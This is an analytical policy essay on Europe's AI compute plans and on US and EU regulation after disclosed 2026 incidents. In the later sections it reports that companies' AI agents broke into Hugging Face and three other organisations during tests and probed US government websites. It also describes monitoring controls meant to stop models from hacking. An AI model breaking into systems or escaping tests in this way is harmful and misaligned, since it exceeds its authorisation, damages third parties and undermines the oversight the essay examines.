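On 22 October 2026, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids to 3 December because it had received none. A lack of bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of disinterest, since companies tend to submit complicated bids at the last moment. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU (2026) moved the Lot 1 deadline again, to February, so that member states could complete their budget procedures and commit money. Later that month, the Lot 2 deadline was moved to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare.

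Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the November delay was "very regrettable", according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said that member states had asked for the delay to arrange financing and contracts, and that she hoped projects could start within a year. She added that the Commission had expected four or five interested groups and had received 77 proposals for 60 locations.

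Budgets explain this delay well. Nobody needs to suppose that governments secretly think it is too late, and the number of proposals suggests that many thought the opposite, or at least wanted a share of the money. Slow budgets can still make a project come too late. If the world's AI compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the current rate in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a site that opens twelve weeks late will have about 17 percent less of the world total than it would have had on time:

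1 − 2.2^(−12/52) ≈ 0.17

The launch of the AI Gigafactories programme is hard to explain with one motive. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists its aims as technological leadership, resilience and strategic autonomy. Strategic autonomy implies concern about foreign dominance, but the term also describes a security policy, and any government would mention leadership when announcing a new industry programme. Trade policy also played a part. The Commission signed letters of intent with the US chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm as a follow-up to a trade deal with the United States, according to the Commission text published by CDE Almería. The most important hardware at the European sites will probably be American.

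In March 2026, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a large non-European cloud company held a dominant position. It argued that dependence on such a company would defeat the purpose of the programme. The argument is reasonable, but excluding Amazon and Microsoft would also remove the strongest competitors of European cloud companies.

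### The Europe 2031 scenario

Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, who wrote *CERN for AI* with two others, have since changed their main recommendation. On 11 June 2026 they and five others published *Europe 2031*, a story about a fictional Commission official, Caroline Dubois, who fails to persuade her superiors that AI is urgent. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, Juijn says Europe should assume that "by default, we have lost that competition" to build leading language models. He would still fund research into new approaches that might one day compete. But he now says that relying only on European-owned data centres with sustainable power is "just not feasible anymore".

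The story begins with Europe dependent on American AI. In 2027, criminals use a powerful open-weight model to attack European hospitals and public offices, many of which have switched to weaker European software. The United States and China then ban the release of such models, so Europe depends even more on closed American ones. When compute runs short in 2029, the US government rations it by country and halves most of Europe's allocation from US cloud companies. European firms fall behind, and foreign companies buy them. In 2031, the US government demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to produce advanced AI chips, and Europe has nothing else to bargain with.

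Europe 2031, a scenario by Juijn and colleagues, treats the summer of 2026 as the turning point. The German chancellor returns from San Francisco in August convinced that Europe must change course at once. He and the French president then choose a popular but inadequate programme of European procurement and investment over a more drastic one. Years later, Dubois remembers those weeks as a time when change seemed possible. The accompanying summary is less dramatic, stating that time is short but Europe can still change course. The scenario therefore rejects the view that action is futile or that it is too late for everything, though it treats one aim as lost and argues that another soon will be.

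The remaining aim is to host a much larger share of the world's AI compute, mostly for running models (inference) rather than training them. Researchers measure this capacity in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power that the data centres can draw. Europe 2031 puts Europe's current share at roughly 5 percent and expects the world total to reach 373 GW by 2031. Under existing plans Europe would then have about 21 GW, still only slightly above 5 percent. The recommended target is 15 percent:

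0.15 × 373 GW ≈ 56 GW

Since European companies couldn't build all this themselves, Europe 2031 recommends that governments create special zones with rapid permits and invite American cloud companies to build there. In return, the companies would keep the data centres under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier models. The US government would hesitate to cut Europe off because US companies would depend on those data centres. Europe 2031 also recommends a coalition with countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have their own strengths in chips, energy or talent.

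The scenario's own figures point to a weakness in its timetable. According to the compute forecast, most of the extra capacity would come online in 2030 or 2031 even if Europe decided to build it in 2026, but in the scenario Washington starts rationing in 2029. For at least a year, Europe's bargaining power would come mainly from data centres still under construction. Those sites might give it some influence over the companies that had paid for them, and the coalition could start sooner. Still, the figures fit a gradual loss of influence with each year of delay better than a sudden loss after one summer.

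### Kaltheuner's reply

The technology policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner shares the frustration with slow EU policy but argues that *Europe 2031* is a bet on one possible future. Its website says it is "not meant to be a prediction" (Europe 2031, 2026), but she objects that it recommends drastic action as though its assumptions were settled. She says a government can err by ignoring a real danger or by committing itself to acting on one that isn't real. *Europe 2031* describes only the consequences of ignoring a real danger.

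Kaltheuner identifies five assumptions that she says must all hold:

- AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, within years.
- The leading models have a real and lasting advantage over the rest.
- That advantage makes their owners rich.
- Countries that use the leading models gain much more than countries that use slightly weaker ones.
- Europe can still compete in robotics and industrial AI.

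If each of the five assumptions had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. That would not justify certainty, but it could justify insurance against a severe loss. Each recommendation also depends on some assumptions more than others. Europe could need access to American models regardless of whether their owners became rich or its own robotics companies succeeded. The second and fourth assumptions matter most for access. The short lag of open-weight models is evidence against those two, although many customers are willing to pay for the newest model, which supports them.

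In her argument about cost, Kaltheuner compares the recommended 55 GW with Europe's present capacity of about 2 GW. However, the compute forecast already expects 21 GW under current plans, so the recommendation adds about 35 GW. Running the full 55 GW continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. The added 35 GW would use roughly 300 terawatt-hours, which is still a lot for a continent with high energy prices and overloaded grids. She expects that Europe would also have to offer tax breaks, looser environmental rules and priority for electricity to attract American companies away from cheaper sites.

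Kaltheuner's most damaging objection concerns the guarantees of access. In the story, Washington rations compute as a routine response to scarcity, and no agreement prevents it. She concludes that a guarantee is worthless if it holds only while it requires no sacrifice from Washington. *Europe 2031* argues that data centres on European soil would make rationing harm the United States too. That might work if Europe could take over the machines and run other models on them, and Kaltheuner accepts that the hardware could in principle run any large model. But in the scenario, no open-weight models good enough for this purpose are available because both superpowers ban them. Kaltheuner disagrees with this prediction because she thinks China would be giving up its best means of competing.

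Dependence on American companies soon looked more dangerous. Three days after the scenario appeared, the US government pushed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its most capable models, according to AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026). The scenario had placed such restrictions in 2029. This supports *Europe 2031*'s diagnosis that Washington can restrict access, but it also supports Kaltheuner's doubts about relying on American companies. Science|Business reports that the Commission similarly found that the "sovereign" cloud services US companies offer did not protect customers from foreign laws or service disruption.

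Kaltheuner still recommends significant spending. Europe could adapt open-weight models or train smaller ones, and public bodies could buy services that let them switch suppliers. European cloud companies won't invest in AI hardware without customers, and customers won't come until the hardware is available, so public purchasing could help start the market. She thinks dominance is a reason to intervene, whereas *Europe 2031* takes it as given and proposes bargaining. Supporters of each approach tend to understate its drawbacks. Hers may leave public services with weaker models for some time, and *Europe 2031*'s would leave Europe paying for machines used mainly to run American products.

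### Specialising

Europe could also choose a field that the leaders do not yet dominate. CFG, which had proposed the frontier laboratory, told the EU in a submission for its 2026 foresight report that Europe's advantage lies in designing ways to monitor, verify and govern the most powerful systems rather than in building them. CFG separately recommended hardware tracking and tamper-evident records that would let Europe act as a trusted third party between the United States and China. Better verification would also weaken Koonin's main reason for thinking that a treaty would be futile.

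This choice doesn't require a leading model or tens of gigawatts, but the superpowers would have to want a referee and accept Europe as one. Until they do, Europe could have excellent inspection technology and no opportunity to use it. Developing the technology would still help if a serious accident made an agreement possible, because governments would not have to invent the tools during the crisis.

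Europe 2031 prefers robotics and industrial AI, where European manufacturers have factories and data that American AI companies lack. Kaltheuner points out that Amazon already has more than a million industrial robots and gives robotics start-ups cloud credits. In a few years, officials could be debating whether it is too late for robotics as well.

### Britain, Canada and Switzerland

Other governments have made narrower bets than a CERN for AI.

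| Country | Public commitment | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, besides spending on public compute | Britain should make AI and not only buy it | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 AI chips, opened in 2025 |
| Canada | C$2 billion for compute, announced in 2024 | Researchers and companies need computing power at home | Up to C$240 million for the developer Cohere |
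| Switzerland | Researchers and time on a public supercomputer | An open model that anyone can inspect | Apertus, released in September 2025 with up to 70 billion parameters |

Britain's motive for funding the Isambard-AI supercomputer is hard to infer from the result. The slogan about making AI reflects concern about dependence, but the previous government announced the machine in 2023, before the present one adopted its AI plan. Scientists wanted a better supercomputer and ministers wanted investment outside London, and either reason could have been enough to fund it.

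Canada divided its funding between private data centres, public supercomputers and help for smaller companies that need to rent compute. Cohere, which develops models for businesses, was to use its award for a data centre built with the American company CoreWeave. This counts as sovereign AI if the aim is to keep a Canadian developer and its machines in the country, but it is a partial success at best if the aim is independence from US suppliers.

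Apertus is the clearest example of a public model that avoids the race. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published its weights, training data and methods. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of training text and then by six to estimate the compute:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Apertus used slightly more training compute than Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5. This suggests that a small country can afford the final training run of a capable model, and that Moonshot's methods, data and experience account for much of the difference in capability between the two models. It does not prove that the Apertus team was less skilled, because Apertus did not aim for the frontier.

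These three programmes show no simple connection between how far ahead the leading companies are and how much a government spends. All three governments faced the same American companies. Switzerland already had a large public supercomputer, Canada had a domestic developer to support, and Britain had unmet demand from its scientists. These starting conditions explain each country's choice at least as well as any belief about whether it was too late to catch up.

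### Who benefits from a last chance

Claims that time is running out have accompanied every stage of the European debate. In 2024, the claim was that the following months could decide whether a CERN for AI would succeed. Early in 2025, CFG wrote that "the time for action is now". In June 2026, Europe 2031 called for the most ambitious programme in post-war European history and warned that Europe would otherwise lose control of its future. These deadlines may be rhetoric, since each passed and a new one replaced it. Or the earlier warnings may have been right and an opportunity did close, which would explain why Juijn no longer expects Europe to catch up in language models.

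People who seek public money have a reason to emphasise deadlines. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the gigafactory bid of the Czech company České Radiokomunikace, complained in Lupa.cz about the November delay and said that Europe needed to "invest massively". His company would receive some of that investment. *Europe 2031* has a less direct interest. Its writers received no money from the AI industry and say they have no profit motive, but they include investors, and its website invites people with talent or capital to help build a new field of work. Some of these people may have sought money because they already believed the warning.

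The warnings seem to have influenced discussion in Brussels. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* describes the scenario as the talk of the city's technology circles. Kaltheuner says that within weeks, participants in closed meetings went from asking how Europe could become sovereign to insisting on access to frontier models at any cost. She also says that after nearly every meeting someone told her privately that they wanted to understand the subject better, so the agreement may have been shallower than it sounded. The gigafactory call opened seven weeks after the scenario appeared, but the Commission had been planning it since 2025, and no published document attributes any change in it to the scenario.

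The compute forecast is a more specific reason to hurry than these general warnings, because large data centres take years to build and connect to the grid. A government that wants the capacity by 2031 has to order it before 2030, whatever it believes about the rest of the story.

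## Case studies of regulation before and after the 2026 incidents

A government can change its position on regulation within weeks if something alarms it. From July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of CFR's respondents had named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for new rules. Comparing decisions from before and after the disclosures therefore roughly tests whether officials came to see action as more urgent or more feasible, and whether they then acted.

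### The first policy window

A policy window is a period when an issue has enough attention for new laws to pass. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that the window ChatGPT opened in late 2022 had been too small for what safety advocates attempted. California's SB 1047 had failed, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety was in danger. The EU had passed its AI Act but had used up much of its political goodwill.

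Leicht, a policy specialist at a think tank, thought advocates had pushed for binding rules too early, because companies notice new paperwork at once and the disasters that rules prevent go unseen. To justify strict rules, advocates also had to describe vivid dangers that had not yet appeared. Some officials became more alarmed about AI-assisted pathogens than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when later findings suggested that current models posed limited risk. Leicht would have preferred to build up government institutes that test models and to hold off on binding rules until the harms were more tangible.

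Leicht did not think it was too late to act, because he expected other opportunities to regulate. He acknowledged that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous too suddenly for smaller accidents to give a warning. In Callander's model, waiting has another disadvantage, which is that the industry's political power grows. Leicht blamed premature bills for organising the opposition, but Callander would expect strong opposition to develop anyway.

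Events since then partly support Leicht. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In December 2025 he signed another order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, as Lautier notes in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. But Newsom signed SB 53 within a year, although Leicht had expected SB 1047's opponents to be more effective next time. SB 53 requires less of developers, so its success doesn't show that the stricter bill could have become law. Leicht had also worried about the US institute for testing models because of its link to Biden's order, but it survived under the new name CAISI.

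### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, OpenAI said its agents had also probed US government websites. By early November, the disclosed incidents had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts.

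Leicht had advised waiting for roughly this kind of event. The breaches were real and public, and investigators could trace them to particular companies. Even so, an official could take them either as a warning of worse to come or as evidence that companies can contain such failures. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the institute's survey of security practitioners closed just before the disclosures, and its lead author is sure that they would have influenced the answers. The institute would have to repeat the survey to confirm this.

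The decisions themselves are easier to compare:

| Decision-maker | Before the July disclosures | After them |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | December 2025: orders legal challenges to state AI laws. June 2026: orders a voluntary scheme for checking models before release | September: rejects a slowdown and signs a voluntary accord. November: says he doesn't mind guardrails |
| US Congress | June 2026: members propose outside audits of frontier developers | September: members propose a ban on superintelligence. December: no agreement on a bill |
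| California | 2025: SB 53 | September: further AI laws |
| European Union | 2024: the AI Act sets a date for enforcement | August: enforcement powers begin on that date |
| United States and China | November 2024: leaders agree that humans should control nuclear weapons decisions | September: leaders agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |

### Measures already under way

On 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the first disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act had set that date two years earlier. Another EU law, which took effect on 27 July, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Commission had proposed that law in 2025, so neither change shows how European officials reacted to the incidents.

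By April 2026, New York had finalised its RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was also under way before July. Lawmakers in both states evidently thought rules were worth attempting even without a public accident to prompt them.

Members of Congress had also begun work on regulation. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan bill described in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Their reaction shows that legislators can agree on audits and still disagree about whether the states or the federal government should regulate.

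Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month. The bill requires incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is close to the conditional rule Winter and Bullock recommend, because Congress would grant it now for officials to use only in an emergency.

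In June, even President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, seemingly because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Audits, incident reports and emergency powers therefore all had supporters in Washington before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

### Pacing as a coordination problem

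In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter about the pace of development. Dario Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Both documents treat a slower pace as possible if developers coordinate. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry agree on a pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, but neither company could set the pace for the whole industry.

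Companies face a similar difficulty to the four governments in the computing centre example, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Pessimism about coordination could therefore be self-fulfilling here too.

Companies have some freedom to act alone. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that Sam Altman said on 29 September that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. One company's delay is weak evidence that the whole industry could keep to a slower pace, especially since other executives saw less need for it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down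 the danger of runaway AI.

Companies that already lead might also benefit from a slower race. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned against letting such companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". This concern about regulatory capture is a reason for officials to examine the details of any pacing agreement, but it does not show that coordination would fail.

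### Trump's reasons for refusing

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had asked for one, as Stanciuc reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Over the following weeks he gave several reasons, which concern different beliefs:

| Stated reason | When | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Fears of an AI takeover are "a hoax" | September | That the risk is serious |
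| Limits would stifle growth and threaten the US lead | September | That slowing down is worth the cost |
| Companies police themselves, and existing laws cover the rest | September | That new rules are needed |
| "If we don't have it, China's going to have it" | November | That US restraint would keep the technology from being built |

Only the last of these is close to a judgement that action would be futile. The others amount to claims that action is unnecessary or unwanted. On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was stating a decision, which suggests he thought braking was possible. In the 2023 Senate hearings, by contrast, Blumenthal predicted that a pause would not happen, whether or not anyone wanted it.

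Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* quotes a more ambiguous remark from 29 September, when Trump said, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." He probably meant that the country shouldn't slow AI down, rather than that nobody could, because he had just promised never to stifle it and went on to mention the US lead. He was blunter about cooperation with China, saying that he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading".

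An official who thinks action is undesirable needs different evidence from one who thinks it is impossible. Proof that inspectors could enforce a slower pace would not persuade a president who objects to the consequences of slowing down. He might respond to evidence that safeguards would preserve the US lead, or to a commitment from China. An agreement that both countries could verify would also weaken the claim that China would build the technology anyway.

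Other officials also described new rules as unnecessary. Vice President JD Vance preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that companies could slow down by themselves and that the government already had the tools it needed, according to CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*. Kratsios accepted that companies could slow down but left the decision to each of them, whereas Amodei argues that companies find it hard to slow down alone.

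Trump sounded more flexible in an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He still opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He called the risks manageable, having previously called them a hoax, but did not say which guardrails he would accept.

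### The White House accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.) Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

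The accord's content suggests that the incidents influenced it. Its controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which is what the agents had done. This match is better evidence of influence than the date alone, but it is not conclusive, since the administration had already been worried about AI hacking in June.

The accord's form suggests less change. The June scheme gave the government a role in examining models, but the accord relies on the companies and the auditors they hire. Crowell & Moring conclude that the White House "apparently went in the other direction" while public concern was rising. Marta would also notice that the accord requires outside auditors to assess whether a company's controls work, while her bill would require testing every new model before release.

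On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. Most of the accord had therefore not been carried out more than two months after its signing.

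The FTC's investigation of leading AI companies shows that the order of announcements can be misleading. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but Baker Botts lists it as an example of rising enforcement pressure after the breaches.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

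Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement extends the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

None of this limits how capable a model may become, so it is closer to the narrow agreements Koonin supports than to the comprehensive treaty he calls futile. The dialogue is evidence against the strongest version of the futility claim, that rivals in an AI race cannot agree on anything. A warning channel is among the easiest measures to accept because each side gives up little and can keep competing. Its value will depend on whether a government uses it after an incident that embarrasses one of its own companies.

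### States and Congress

California passed further AI laws in September, after the incidents. California legislators usually introduce bills by February, and the governor signs most of them in September, so these laws were probably introduced before July, although legislators could have amended them late in the process. Anthropic used some of the laws' language in a federal bill that it drafted and shared with members of Congress.

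Anthropic's draft would require developers to test their models, report serious incidents, and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The Department of Commerce would need permission from a federal judge in Washington, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order directly. The draft would also override some state laws. It fits Callander's prediction that an industry will use its power to shape rules as well as to block them, even though it would impose real duties on Anthropic.

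In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to access secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents had already shown. The bill suggests that some legislators considered a pause feasible, or at least worth demanding.

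Democrats then won the midterm elections on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law would need at least four Republican senators. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member voted and no Democrat defected. Trump's new openness to guardrails could therefore matter a great deal.

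*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. In early December, lawmakers still had not agreed on the main contents of a law or on whether it should override state laws, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January must start again.

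Phil Aroneanu, who directs a campaign to halt frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. His argument makes sense if Congress mainly lacks time, but it is weaker in Callander's model, where a pause would also slow legislators' learning.

### Whether the incidents caused the changes

The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because legislators wrote one version before the incidents and began revising it afterwards. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill without her Republican co-author's agreement. Her version would expand incident reporting, as expected after the breaches. It would also add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors, and override only state laws less strict than the bill. The change on state laws is easier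 to explain by the Democrats' election victory, which gave them less reason to compromise.

The election may also explain Trump's softer tone. He called AI fears a hoax in September, when several incidents were already public, and accepted guardrails five days after his party lost. Xiao Qian, a specialist in AI governance at Tsinghua University, points out this timing in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times). But the incidents may still have contributed indirectly, if they persuaded people to vote for candidates who promised stricter rules.

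The available polling does not show whether voters were worried about frontier AI risk in particular. According to Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Because the exit poll grouped AI with data centres, someone worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone worried about escaping agents.

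iDNES.cz's *Trump se opřel do kritiků umělé inteligence* attributes growing public concern to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill humanity. The Associated Press reports that urgency in Congress grew in December after hearings about Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws.

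The incidents probably made some officials see the risks as more urgent, since new proposals on agents, hacking and loss of control address what the companies had disclosed. There is less evidence that the incidents changed officials' beliefs about feasibility. Legislators had proposed audits and emergency powers before July, and the administration still preferred voluntary measures in December. Researchers could learn more from drafts and internal messages that showed when and why each provision was added to a bill.

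The state and European laws show that governments can adopt some rules for frontier AI, but not that those rules reduce the risk. Incident counts would be a poor measure of that at first, because a law that makes companies report incidents will probably increase the number that become public. A regulator would learn more by checking whether a company fixed the fault it reported and whether its agents could still escape in a repeat of the same test.
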